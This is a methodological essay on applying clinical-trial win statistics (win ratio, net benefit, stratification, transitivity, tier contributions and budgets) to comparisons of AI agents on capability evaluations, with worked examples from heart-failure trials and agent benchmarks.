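The win odds can be calculated directly from the net benefit. For agent evaluations, the net benefit is probably the better headline measure because it is easier to explain, with the win ratio and the share of ties reported next to it. Dong, Hoaglin and colleagues explain in *The stratified win statistics (win ratio, win odds, and net benefit)* that all three measures test the same hypothesis, that wins and losses are equally likely, and give similar P-values.

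### Why 100 pairs are not 100 observations

AISI's ten runs of each model produce 100 pairs, but those pairs aren't independent because each run appears in ten of them. If an unlucky command had made one of GPT-5.5's three successful runs fail, six pairs would have changed from ties to wins for Mythos Preview, and four from losses for Mythos Preview to ties.

The correct 95% interval for AISI's 42 wins and 12 losses is the one for the odds ratio, about 0.5 to 22. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (Kronthaler, Schwenkglenks and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for the uncertainty of a win ratio, but it is for matched pairs, where each patient appears only once. Applying it to AISI's results would give an interval of about 1.8 to 6.7, which would make the evidence that Mythos Preview is better look stronger than it is.

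The usual solution treats the net benefit as a *U-statistic*, an average over all pairs whose uncertainty comes from the individual runs. Bebu and Lachin (2016) used this theory in *Large sample inference for a win ratio analysis of a composite outcome* to construct confidence intervals for both the net benefit and the win ratio. The idea is to give each run an average score against all of the other agent's runs, as *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) also describes.

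For AISI's two models, the calculation is short:

1. Each successful run of Mythos Preview beats seven runs of GPT-5.5 and ties with three, so its average score is +0.7. Each failed run loses to three and ties with seven, so it scores −0.3. The mean over the ten runs is 0.3, the net benefit.
2. The variance of these ten scores is 0.267. Dividing by ten runs gives 0.027.
3. From the other side, Mythos Preview averages −0.4 against each successful run of GPT-5.5 and +0.6 against each failed one. The variance of these scores is 0.233, and dividing by ten gives 0.023.
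4. The two parts add up to 0.05, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.22.

The 95% interval for the net benefit is therefore about −14 to +74 points. Treating the 100 pairs as independent would have given a standard error of 0.07 and an interval of +17 to +43 points.

The *bootstrap* reaches a similar result by resampling. A computer draws ten runs at random, with replacement, from each agent's ten, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It compares all the pairs again, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The computer has to resample runs rather than pairs, because resampling pairs would introduce the same error as the simple formula.

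With so few runs, the bootstrap doesn't work well for the win ratio. In about 3.4% of resamples, Mythos Preview would have no losses, either because all ten of its drawn runs were successes or because all ten of GPT-5.5's were failures. Dividing by zero losses makes the win ratio infinite, and because this happens in more than 2.5% of resamples, the upper end of the 95% interval is infinite too. The net benefit always stays between −100 and +100 points, which is another reason to prefer it for small evaluations.

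A *permutation test* calculates how often a difference this large would arise if the two models were equally capable. It pools the 20 runs and reassigns ten to each model. There are only 184,756 ways to do this, so a computer can try them all, and 37% of them produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. In simulations by Song and colleagues, permutation gave better error rates than the U-statistic method for the net benefit, though the advantage was smaller for the win ratio.

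### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs per agent are enough to detect a very large difference. If every run of a new agent gets further than every run of the old one, the new agent wins all 100 pairs. If the agents were equally capable, one or the other would win all 100 pairs in about one of every 92,000 evaluations.

An advantage short of near-total dominance is harder to establish. If no runs tie and the agents are equally capable, the permutation formula that Song and colleagues give implies a standard error of 0.26 for the net benefit. To reach significance at the 5% level, an agent needs a net benefit of about 52 points, which means winning 76% of pairs and losing 24%. That is a win ratio of 3.2, far above those in the heart trials. An agent whose true advantage was that large would still miss significance about half the time.

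If the true completion rates of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were 60% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten runs also can't show that a capability is absent, because an agent that fails all ten could still have a completion rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Adding tiers can increase statistical power when runs are scarce. Kronthaler and colleagues simulated a planned trial of screening for a hormone disorder, with 255 patients per group. The first tier was whether patients had high blood pressure, and the second was the change in their medication. The win ratio detected the assumed effect in 87% of simulations, compared with 30% for blood pressure alone and 73% for medication alone. However, medication decided about two-thirds of the pairs. An agent evaluation could gain power by adding milestones as a tier below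 completion, but a significant result might then come almost entirely from the milestones.

### What pairing discards

Each pair adds only 1, 0 or −1 to the total, so the win ratio doesn't measure how far ahead the winner was. Agents A and B from the discussion of weights are an extreme case. A always stops halfway, while B completes half of its runs and reaches no milestones in the rest. B's successful runs beat all of A's runs and its failed runs lose to all of them, so B wins half the pairs and loses half. The win ratio and win odds are both 1, and the net benefit is 0.

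The result would be the same if A always stopped at the first milestone, or always at the third. Under equal weights, A's mean score would be 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, but in both cases A would still lose to B's successes and beat B's failures. Avoiding weights therefore leaves the evaluator unable to distinguish an agent that barely starts from one that almost finishes.

Suppose B completes the task in 40% of its runs instead of half. A now wins 60% of the pairs and has a win ratio of 1.5, although it never completes the task. This happens even with completion at the top of the list, because completion decides only the 40% of pairs that include one of B's successes. In the other 60%, neither run is complete and A wins on milestones, and each of those wins counts as much as a win on completion.

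The win ratio also counts a small difference as a full win. On AISI's network, reaching step 23 rather than step 22 counts as much as reaching step 32 rather than failing at once. *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2026) proposes continuous weights instead, but these again require deciding how much each difference should count.

The measures also don't show how capable either agent is, which is a more serious loss for capability thresholds. Suppose one agent completes an attack in 2% of runs and its predecessor in 1%. If completion is the only tier, the win ratio is 2.02, the net benefit is 1 point and the win odds are 1.02. All three measures are the same if the agents complete the attack in 99% and 98% of runs. Almost all the pairs are ties in both cases, but in the first case both runs usually fail and in the second both usually succeed. Evaluators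 can distinguish the cases by reporting the completion rates, or by splitting the ties into pairs where both runs failed and pairs where both succeeded.

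## Combining results across tasks of different kinds

An evaluator can compare two agents on very different tasks without deciding how much each task matters. Combining those comparisons into one number requires that decision, unless one agent does at least as well as the other on every task.

### Comparing runs only within a task

Suppose a test suite contains AISI's 32-step network and a laboratory protocol with five milestones. It would be hard to establish whether step 20 of the network is worth more than milestone 3 of the protocol. The evaluator can avoid this question by comparing network runs only with network runs and protocol runs only with protocol runs. Each task can have its own outcome levels and order of priority, and each produces its own net benefit between −1 and +1. Trials that divide patients into strata can work the same way. Mou and colleagues, for example, compare pairs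 only within each stratum.

Comparing runs only within the same task also prevents errors when agents have different numbers of runs on each task. Suppose Agent G completes 90% of its runs on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while Agent H completes 80% and 10%. If G makes 10 easy runs and 40 hard ones, and H makes 40 easy and 10 hard, G completes 17 of its 50 runs and H completes 33. Comparing every G run with every H run (2,500 pairs) gives G a net benefit of −0.32, even though G is better on both tasks. Comparing pairs within each task gives +0.10 on both.

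Net benefit has the same unit on every task, but equal values needn't mean equal progress. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (Gasparyan, Folkvaljon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one group's average result is one point higher than the other's. If the variance is 1 in both groups, the better group wins 76% of pairs, a net benefit of 0.52. If the better group's variance is 4 instead, it wins only 67%, a net benefit of about 0.35. So an agent with the same average lead on two tasks could have a smaller net benefit on the task where its results vary more.

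A task with detailed milestones can also influence an average more than a pass/fail task. Agent C's net benefit, for example, was 21 points with four outcome levels and 13 with completion alone. A tier's influence depends on how often pairs tie on the tiers above it, so the same list of priorities could measure mostly completion on one task and mostly cost on another.

### Where the weights return

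Suppose an evaluator tests a new agent and its predecessor on three tasks that would take a human expert 1, 4 and 20 hours. Completion is the only tier, so the net benefit is the difference between the completion rates:

| Task | New agent | Predecessor | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | +0.40 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 40% | +0.10 |
| 20 hours | 0% | 20% | −0.20 |

With equal weights, the average is +0.10 and the new agent looks better. With weights proportional to human hours, the average is (1 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.10 − 20 × 0.20) / 25, or −0.13, and it looks worse. Other methods give different answers again:

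| Weights based on | 1 hour | 4 hours | 20 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal) | 33% | 33% | 33% | +0.10 |
| Human hours | 4% | 16% | 80% | −0.13 |
| Runs, with 40, 20 and 5 per agent | 62% | 31% | 8% | +0.26 |
| Pairs, with the same runs | 79% | 20% | 1% | +0.33 |
| Precision, with 10 runs per agent on each task | 26% | 18% | 56% | +0.01 |
| A hierarchical model, with the same 10 runs | 32% | 28% | 40% | +0.08 |

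*Equal weights* assume that the suite contains each kind of task in the right proportion. If the evaluator adds a near-copy of the one-hour task, the average rises from +0.10 to about +0.18. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) also points out that improvement may be easier on some tasks than on others, even if all the scores use the same scale. An average then gives more reward for improvement on the tasks where improvement is easier.

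An evaluator can give equal weight to groups of tasks instead. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 code repositories. One agent based on Claude 4.5 Opus solves 79.2% of the problems, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code solves 78.8%. When every repository counts equally, their scores are 76.8% and 78.0%, so the order reverses. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so neither order is well established.

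*Weights based on human hours* make a 20-hour task count 20 times as much as a one-hour task. Length is relevant if the concern is agents that work alone for a long time, but it is less obvious why a task's importance should be exactly proportional to its length.

#### Runs and pairs in EMPULSE

*The stratified win ratio* (2018) adapts a standard method for combining odds ratios. It multiplies the wins in each stratum by a weight, adds them up, does the same with the losses and divides the two totals:

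stratified win ratio = Σ wₛWₛ / Σ wₛLₛ

Here Wₛ and Lₛ are the numbers of wins and losses in stratum *s*. The usual weight wₛ is 1 divided by the number of patients in the stratum. A stratum with twice as many patients has four times as many pairs, so this weight makes each stratum's influence roughly proportional to its number of patients.

Pocock, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *The win ratio method in heart failure trials*, show the calculation for EMPULSE, which had two strata:

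| | Newly diagnosed heart failure | Worsening chronic heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 175 | 355 |
| Pairs | 7,656 | 31,506 |
| Wins for empagliflozin | 3,979 | 17,275 |
| Losses | 3,078 | 12,431 |
| Win ratio | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The stratified win ratio is 1.36, with a 95% interval of 1.09 to 1.68. Adding up the wins and losses across strata would give the larger stratum 80% of the pairs, though it has only 67% of the patients, and the result would be 1.37. Ignoring the strata and comparing all 70,225 pairs gives 1.38. The choice of method hardly mattered because the drug's estimated effect was similar in both strata.

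The choice of weights would matter much more in the three-task example. Evaluators can afford more runs on short tasks, so weights based on runs or pairs partly reflect what the runs cost. With 40, 20 and 5 runs per agent, counting pairs gives the one-hour task 79% of the weight, which evaluators are unlikely to choose deliberately. If each task has the same number of runs, both methods weight the tasks equally.

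Pocock and colleagues advise caution about using many strata because the number of pairs is roughly inversely proportional to the number of strata. With 20 tasks and ten runs per agent on each, only 2,000 of the 40,000 possible pairs are within a task. But they recommend stratifying by a factor that strongly affects the outcome, as the task clearly does. Comparing a run on an easy task with a run on a hard one provides little information about the agents, so the evaluator probably loses little by leaving out pairs from different tasks.

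#### Precision, threat models and partial pooling

*Weighting by precision* gives more weight to tasks with less random variation. This works well if the agent's true advantage is the same on every task, which seems unlikely when the tasks differ this much. It also favors tasks that both agents nearly always fail, because their results vary little. In the example, the 20-hour task gets 56% of the weight, partly because the new agent failed all ten runs. If the predecessor had also failed all its runs, the estimated variance would be zero and the weight infinite.

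A threat model describes who might misuse an agent and how. It is a better source of weights because it connects the tasks to harm. Analysts could weight each task by how often an attacker would need it and how much damage would follow. These estimates are uncertain, but others can at least challenge them.

A weighted average may also be the wrong calculation for a given threat model. If an attack requires all three tasks and success on each is independent, the predecessor completes 4% of attacks (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) and the new agent completes none. If any one of the three tasks is enough, the new agent succeeds 95% of the time and its predecessor 76%.

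*A hierarchical model* assumes that the agent's true net benefits on the tasks come from a common distribution. It estimates the mean of that distribution and pulls each task's result toward it, pulling noisier results more strongly. In the example, the mean is about +0.08, and the three estimates move from +0.40, +0.10 and −0.20 to about +0.28, +0.09 and −0.14.

This *partial pooling* helps when each task has only a few runs. It assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a larger lead on one task than on another. Task length would be such a reason, so the model should probably include it, but three tasks are far too few to estimate its effect. The model also still weights the tasks, because its mean describes an average task from the assumed distribution, which may contain far more short tasks than an attacker would face.

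### When the weights don't matter

If the new agent had a net benefit of at least zero on all three tasks and above zero on at least one, it would come out ahead under any positive weights. The evaluator could then call it better on this suite without defending a particular set of weights.

With many tasks and few runs, an agent that is better on every task will rarely appear better on every task. If it has an 80% chance of showing its lead on each of 20 tasks, it will show a lead on all 20 only about 1% of the time. An observed loss on one task is therefore weak evidence against dominance, and the evaluator should look at the interval for each task.

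An agent can have a favorable stratified win ratio and still do worse in some strata. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* describes its stratified test as a test of dominance within each stratum, which seems to overstate what the test can establish. In the three-task example, the equally weighted win ratio is 1.67 even though the new agent loses on the longest task.

When neither agent dominates, the evaluator can report the range of averages over all the weights that they consider reasonable:

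| Condition on the weights | Range of the average |
|---|---|
| None | −0.20 to +0.40 |
| Every task has at least 20% | −0.02 to +0.22 |
| Longer tasks count at least as much as shorter ones | −0.20 to +0.10 |

Without any conditions on the weights, the range runs from the worst task's score to the best task's score. The conditions are still judgments, but people may find it easier to agree that a 20-hour task matters at least as much as a one-hour task than to agree on exact weights.

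Huang proposes a related measure, the smallest change in the weights that would eliminate an agent's lead. Starting from equal weights, the evaluator would have to move about 17 percentage points of weight from the one-hour task to the 20-hour task. If an agent leads on every task, no change is large enough and the measure is infinite.

An experiment by Zhang and Hardt suggests that rankings often depend on weights when tasks rank models differently. They replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models and so affects an average in the same way as lowering the task's weight. The most damaging changes they found altered rankings more on benchmarks whose tasks differed more in how they ranked models (the correlation was 0.96 on one measure of change and 0.77 on another). Evaluators want a suite to cover different abilities, but greater variety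 makes a single ranking less reliable.

### Ranking three or more agents

One way to avoid comparing the size of gains is to let each task rank the agents and then combine the rankings. Social choice theory studies the same problem in elections, where voters rank candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

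- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter prefers A to B, A ranks above B overall.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always determines the result.

Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Many benchmarks rank models by *mean win rate*, the average share of comparisons that a model wins against the others across all tasks. It fails the third condition, as an example with nine tasks shows:

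| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie, with each winning 10 of its 18 comparisons. After model 4 joins, model 2 wins 19 of 27 and model 1 wins 16, although the order of the first three models is the same on every task as before. (Zhang and Hardt give model 1 a count of 17, but their rankings imply 16.) Deciding each pair by a majority of tasks produces no overall winner here, because model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

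The problem also occurs in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by combining their accuracy, speed and answer length. In 44 of the subjects, there was a case where adding one model reversed the order of two others. These rankings combine measures rather than tasks, but the calculation is the same.

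One way around Arrow's theorem is majority voting, which Gordienko and colleagues say gives a consistent ranking if the models can be arranged on a line so that each voter has one favorite and likes models less the further they are from it. The condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. Agent tasks might also meet it if agents ranged from quick to persistent and more persistent agents did best on longer tasks, but evaluators would have to check.

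*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that Arrow also assumes nobody can compare one voter's gains with another's. Allowing such comparisons makes more rules available. Task weights make the equivalent comparison for agent tasks, because they set how much a gain on one task is worth relative to a gain on another. An evaluator who can justify weights therefore has less reason to rely on rankings alone.

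An evaluator usually doesn't need to rank many agents to apply a relative threshold. They can compare the new agent with one fixed reference, and testing a third agent won't change that result if the weights stay fixed.

Mean win rate does have the advantage of being harder to manipulate than a plain average. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, a developer would have to train on to put a model first. The median across models was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under a plain average. This advantage matters less for dangerous capabilities, where a developer is more likely to benefit from a low score than a high one.

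#### The Bradley–Terry model

Evaluators who compare many agents in pairs often use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each agent *i* a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(agent *i* beats agent *j*) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) use it on 30 tasks, from data analysis to making animated videos. A language model judges pairs of outputs on the same task, and they combine the results from all tasks into one table of wins before fitting the statistical model. The language model never compares a video with a spreadsheet, but a win on either counts the same.

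With two agents and no ties, exp(β₁ − β₂) is the win ratio. With more agents, the model assumes that odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, whatever the mix of tasks. The model therefore can't represent the cycle in the nine-task example. It also ranks agents by total wins when every pair meets equally often, so adding model 4 would again put model 2 ahead of model 1.

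### More runs or more tasks

Many published rankings don't support the claim that one agent is better than the next. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified, giving each repository equal weight. To count as a winner, a submission had to lead by at least two percentage points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only five pairs had a winner that didn't depend materially on this change in weighting. One result did depend on it, and the other 39 were too uncertain or too close. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, none of the intervals excluded zero. These submissions were close competitors by design, and larger gaps are easier to establish. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, four of six pairs had a clear winner.

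The uncertainty depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of runs, because runs on the same task share its peculiarities. With *T* tasks, equal weights and *n* runs per agent on each, the variance of the average net benefit is roughly

τ²/*T* + σ²/(*nT*)

where τ² measures how much the agent's true lead varies between tasks and σ² measures the random variation between runs. More runs reduce only the second term. If τ is 0.3 and σ² is 0.5 (as in the results of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's network), the standard errors are:

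| Tasks | Runs per agent on each task | Total runs per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.08 |

Fifty tasks run once each give a more precise average than five tasks run a thousand times each, with one-hundredth as many runs. This assumes the tasks resemble a random sample of the tasks of interest, but evaluators' tasks generally aren't a random sample. If the suite leaves out a whole kind of attack, the formula doesn't include the error from that omission.

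A bootstrap that resamples only runs gives an interval for the tasks tested. To generalize to similar tasks, the evaluator has to resample whole tasks, as Huang does where the data allow it. Medical researchers face a similar problem in trials that assign entire hospitals to one treatment, and *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) defines win measures for such designs. Each pair in these trials has to compare patients from different hospitals, since each hospital has only one treatment. Evaluators can have both agents attempt every task, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out.

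In the three-task example, with ten runs per agent on each task, the average is +0.10. An interval that reflects only the variation between runs is about −0.11 to +0.31. If the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other tasks, the usual interval from three results is about −0.65 to +0.85, and more runs on the same three tasks would hardly narrow it.

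## How these measures mislead, and how to check

More runs can't fix every problem with comparing agents in pairs. For example, agent A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, and more runs only make this cycle more certain.

### Agents that beat each other in a circle

Suppose three new agents attempt the same task (they are not the A, B and C of earlier examples). Each has three equally likely results:

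| Agent | Furthest step in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

The three agents have equal means, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 5 of 9 pairs of runs. A gets its five wins over B because its best run beats all three of B's and its other two runs both beat B's worst. The win ratio is 1.25 in each comparison, so no agent is best. The numbers come from *Interpretational Challenges of the Win Ratio in Analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025), which uses them for three imaginary treatments.

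Margins can also produce a circle, as they did with runs X, Y and Z, but those runs had no clear order. Here the nine runs have a clear order, and the circle appears only when the evaluator compares agents. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026) separate the two problems in the same way in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, and point out that neither a larger sample nor longer follow-up removes the second kind of circle.

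The advantages in a circle can be much larger than 5 to 4. Lumley's *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test* describes four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron. Each die beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability 2/3, so all four win ratios are 2. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) reports a circle in real data on how long patients lived.

Comparing only two agents can't produce a circular ranking. The risk arises when evaluators use a relative threshold and always take the previous model as the baseline. If a developer released A, then C, then B and then A again, each new release would beat the one before it, even though the last agent is the same as the first.

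#### Why pairwise comparisons allow it

A method of comparison is *transitive* if A beating B and B beating C guarantees that A beats C. Lumley and Gillen proved in *Characterising transitive two-sample tests* (2015) that, apart from some unusual exceptions, a transitive test must compare a single number calculated separately for each group, such as a mean or a completion rate.

A test is transitive exactly when it is equivalent to comparing one number per agent, computed from that agent's results alone. If each agent has such a number, the evaluator only has to put the numbers in order, and that order can't contain a cycle. Conversely, if a test is transitive, it puts all possible distributions of results in order, with tied distributions sharing a place. Each place can be given a number, so the test is equivalent to comparing those numbers. The win ratio has no such number, because agent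 A's share of wins depends on its opponent's results as well as its own.

*A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* (2015) describes one exception that is useful to evaluators, a test that compares one statistic and uses a second only to break ties. This test is transitive, even though no single number can replace the pair. An evaluator could therefore rank agents by completion rate and then by mean step without any risk of a circular ranking. But one lucky completion would override every difference in progress.

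Using a fixed reference agent also prevents circular rankings, because each new agent gets a single number, its win ratio against that reference. But the order depends on which agent is the reference. Agent C ranks first (1.25) and B last (0.80) when A is the reference, while A ranks first and C last when B is the reference.

#### Checking for a circle

The simplest check is to plot the share of each agent's runs that reach each step. In the example, all of C's runs reach step 3, compared with two-thirds of A's and B's, but B leads at step 6 and A at step 9. An agent whose curve is never below another's can't score lower than that agent under any positive weights or lose the pairwise comparison. If every pair of agents has one curve that is never below the other, the pairwise comparisons can't form a circle.

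When curves cross, the ranking depends on how much each step counts, even if no circle results. *Ordinal data* (2025) concludes that anyone who won't put numbers on the levels must either have good reason to believe the true curves don't cross or accept that most comparisons have no answer. This is strict but correct. An evaluator can avoid circles either by choosing weights or by leaving some agents unranked.

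Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes look for conditions under which two comparisons settle the third. If A beats B and B beats C, then A can't lose to C as long as

P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) ≥ 1/2

In terms of win ratios, this means that B's win ratio against C has to be at least

(*w* + 1) / (*w* − 1)

where *w* is A's win ratio against B. With *w* = 1.25, as in the example, B would need a win ratio of 9 against C.

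Their main example is warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes. It beat the usual care of the 1980s with an estimated win ratio of 2.51, so a newer drug would need a win ratio of at least 2.32 against warfarin for us to be certain that it also beats the older care. Dabigatran's estimate against warfarin was 1.52. These two win ratios therefore can't rule out that dabigatran is worse than 1980s care, though they don't suggest that it is.

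Every circle of three also contains at least one win ratio of 1.618 or less. One of the other two can be arbitrarily high, so an agent that beats its predecessor in 99% of pairs could still belong to a circle. In that circle, the winner of each of the other two comparisons would win fewer than 51% of pairs. Comparing agents on completion alone can't produce a circle, and neither can results that all follow normal distributions. But agent results are unlikely to look normal when many runs get stuck at the same difficult step.

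These guarantees apply to true win ratios, but evaluators have only estimates. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes consider the question settled for women because dabigatran's win ratio of 1.79 exceeds a threshold of 1.38. That threshold is based on an estimated win ratio of 6.25 for warfarin, with a 95% interval that starts at 2.22. If warfarin's true win ratio were 2.22, the threshold would be 2.64, which is above 1.79, and the guarantee would fail. The proofs also assume a single outcome and no ties, while agent comparisons often have several tiers and many ties.

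Lumley and Gillen consider circles a flaw in the test, but Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes see them as useful evidence that no treatment is clearly superior, which a comparison of single numbers would hide. Someone has to act on the result of a threshold decision, so it seems better to rank agents by completion rate and treat a circle as a warning that the ranking is fragile.

### Low tiers that decide most pairs

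TRILUMINATE compared a clip that repairs a leaking heart valve with medical therapy alone, in 350 patients. The first tier was death or valve surgery, the second was hospital stays for heart failure, and the third was an improvement of at least 15 points on a quality-of-life questionnaire. After one year the win ratio was 1.48, from 11,348 wins and 7,643 losses. Pocock and colleagues show where the result came from:

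| Tier | Clip | Medical therapy | Contribution to net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 16 patients | 18 patients | +0.8 |
| Hospital stays per patient-year | 0.21 | 0.17 | −3.0 |
| Questionnaire up by at least 15 points | 73 patients | 39 patients | +14.4 |
| All tiers | | | +12.1 |

The contributions don't quite add up because of rounding. On the first two tiers together, the clip lost slightly more pairs than it won. The improvement in quality of life was large and may well be real, but patients knew which treatment they had, and a questionnaire is the outcome this knowledge is most likely to affect.

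Rare outcomes at the top of a list leave most pairs to the outcomes below, and agent evaluations are very exposed to this. Suppose Agents J and K make 100 runs each. J completes the task once and K four times. Each stops at a foothold in 30 runs and achieves nothing in the rest. The evaluator breaks the remaining ties by cost, and J is usually cheaper:

| Tier | J's wins | J's losses | Contribution (points) |
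|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 96 | 396 | −3.0 |
| Foothold | 1,980 | 2,070 | −0.9 |
| Lower cost | 4,000 | 1,458 | +25.4 |
| All tiers | 6,076 | 3,924 | +21.5 |

J's win ratio against K is 1.55, although J completes the task a quarter as often and is no better at getting a foothold. Completion ranks first but decides only 492 of the 10,000 pairs. The win ratio gives equal weight to wins on different tiers, which Ajufo and colleagues list among the method's fallacies.

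#### Removing and reordering tiers

The first check is a table like this one, and it is a warning sign if the top tier favors one agent while the total favors the other. The second check is to remove tiers from the bottom and recalculate the win ratio. Without cost, J's win ratio falls from 1.55 to 0.84, so the claim that J is better depends entirely on cost.

ATTRibute-CM, a trial of the heart drug acoramidis, passed the same check. A blood marker of heart strain contributed 16.3 of the 27.8 points of net benefit, which made the win ratio of 1.8 look doubtful. Counting only deaths and hospital stays lowered the win ratio to 1.5, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.0, so the drug still showed an advantage without the marker.

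Changing the order of the tiers is a further check, and it can also reveal a problem with their contributions. If the evaluator puts J and K's foothold tier above completion, the win ratio stays at 1.55 because the two milestones are nested. But for the same runs, the foothold now contributes −3.0 points and completion −0.9, so a tier's contribution depends partly on its position. The evaluator should therefore also report the completion rates, which are 1% for J and 4% for K, and the foothold rates, which are 31% and 34%. Moving cost up to second place, behind completion, would make matters worse, since cost would then decide nearly all of the 9,508 pairs that tie on completion.

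A low tier can decide most pairs without making the result misleading. In EMPULSE, the trial of empagliflozin in acute heart failure, 69.5% of pairs were still tied after deaths and heart failure events, and the symptom questionnaire contributed 8.8 of the 14.9 points. But the drug group also had fewer deaths than the placebo group (11 against 22) and fewer heart failure events (36 against 52). The questionnaire favored the drug too, so it strengthened the evidence without changing its direction.

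A low tier can also hide a difference. RELIEVE-HF tested a shunt between two chambers of the heart in 508 patients and found a win ratio of 0.89, with an interval of 0.72 to 1.09. Among patients whose hearts still pumped fairly well, 22 died with the shunt and 7 without it. Among the others, 13 died with it and 20 without. The questionnaire at the bottom of the list showed no effect, and removing it made the difference between the two groups clearer (the P-value fell from 0.0275 to 0.01). A random tie-breaker would dilute a real difference between agents in the same way.

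The best fix is to end the list at the last outcome relevant to the question and report cost separately. Thomsen and colleagues similarly advise against combining outcomes of vastly different severity. An evaluator who has a reason to keep cost in the list can state in advance that a win ratio above 1 won't count as progress if removing cost brings it below 1.

### Budgets and unfinished runs

In TRILUMINATE, patients with the clip had more hospital stays than the control group at one year (0.21 against 0.17 per patient-year), but fewer at two years. The American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *Trial to Evaluate Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients* (2023), gives two-year rates of 0.19 with the clip and 0.26 without it. The hospital-stay tier therefore counted against the device at one year but would probably have counted in its favor at two.

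The two results aren't strictly comparable. *Reframing tricuspid regurgitation in Europe* reports 572 patients in the two-year analysis and 350 in the one-year analysis. By two years, 61.5% of the control group had had a valve intervention, mostly because the trial let them switch to the clip after the first year. The two-year rates therefore partly compare getting the clip early with getting it late.

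Even without such complications, the length of a trial affects its win ratio. As follow-up gets longer, more patients die or have other severe events, so the upper tiers decide more pairs. A larger token budget can do the same for agents by giving them time to complete the task. Here is an invented comparison between a fast agent and a persistent one, with completion as the only tier:

| Budget per run | Fast agent completes | Persistent agent completes | Fast agent's win ratio |
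|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 30% | 10% | 3.86 |
| 30 million tokens | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 100 million tokens | 30% | 50% | 0.43 |

All three win ratios are correct, and an evaluator who reports only one of them has chosen the winner by choosing the budget.

Runs that stop early cause a less visible version of this problem. Suppose the evaluator plans 100 million tokens per run, but a deadline stops half of the persistent agent's runs at 10 million. If the evaluator compares each pair over the budget that both runs had, as heart trials do with follow-up time, half of the pairs use the first row of the table and half use the last. The win ratio is then exactly 1, so the agents look equally good. If the deadline had stopped only a fifth of those runs, the win ratio would have been 0.59, even though neither agent had changed.

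Without a fixed time horizon, the ordinary win ratio compares different pairs over different periods, so it doesn't correspond to a well-defined treatment effect. *Making censored pairs count* (2026) makes this objection, following work by Mao. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* adds that the win ratio fails the E9(R1) guideline's standard of robustness to early dropout. A test for any difference between treatments is safer. Thomsen and colleagues note that such a test remains valid even when the size of the win ratio depends on follow-up, because two identical treatments have a win ratio of 1 over any period.

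#### A common budget

The first repair is to give every run the same budget and compare results only at that budget. *Covariate Adjustment for Time-Restricted Marginal Win Statistics in Randomized Trials* (2026) measures the horizon from the day each patient joins the trial rather than to a shared calendar date. For agents, this means counting tokens from the start of each run. *Estimation and Inference of the Win Ratio for Two Hierarchical Endpoints* (2026) explains that the true win ratio still depends on the horizon, but it no longer depends on who drops out.

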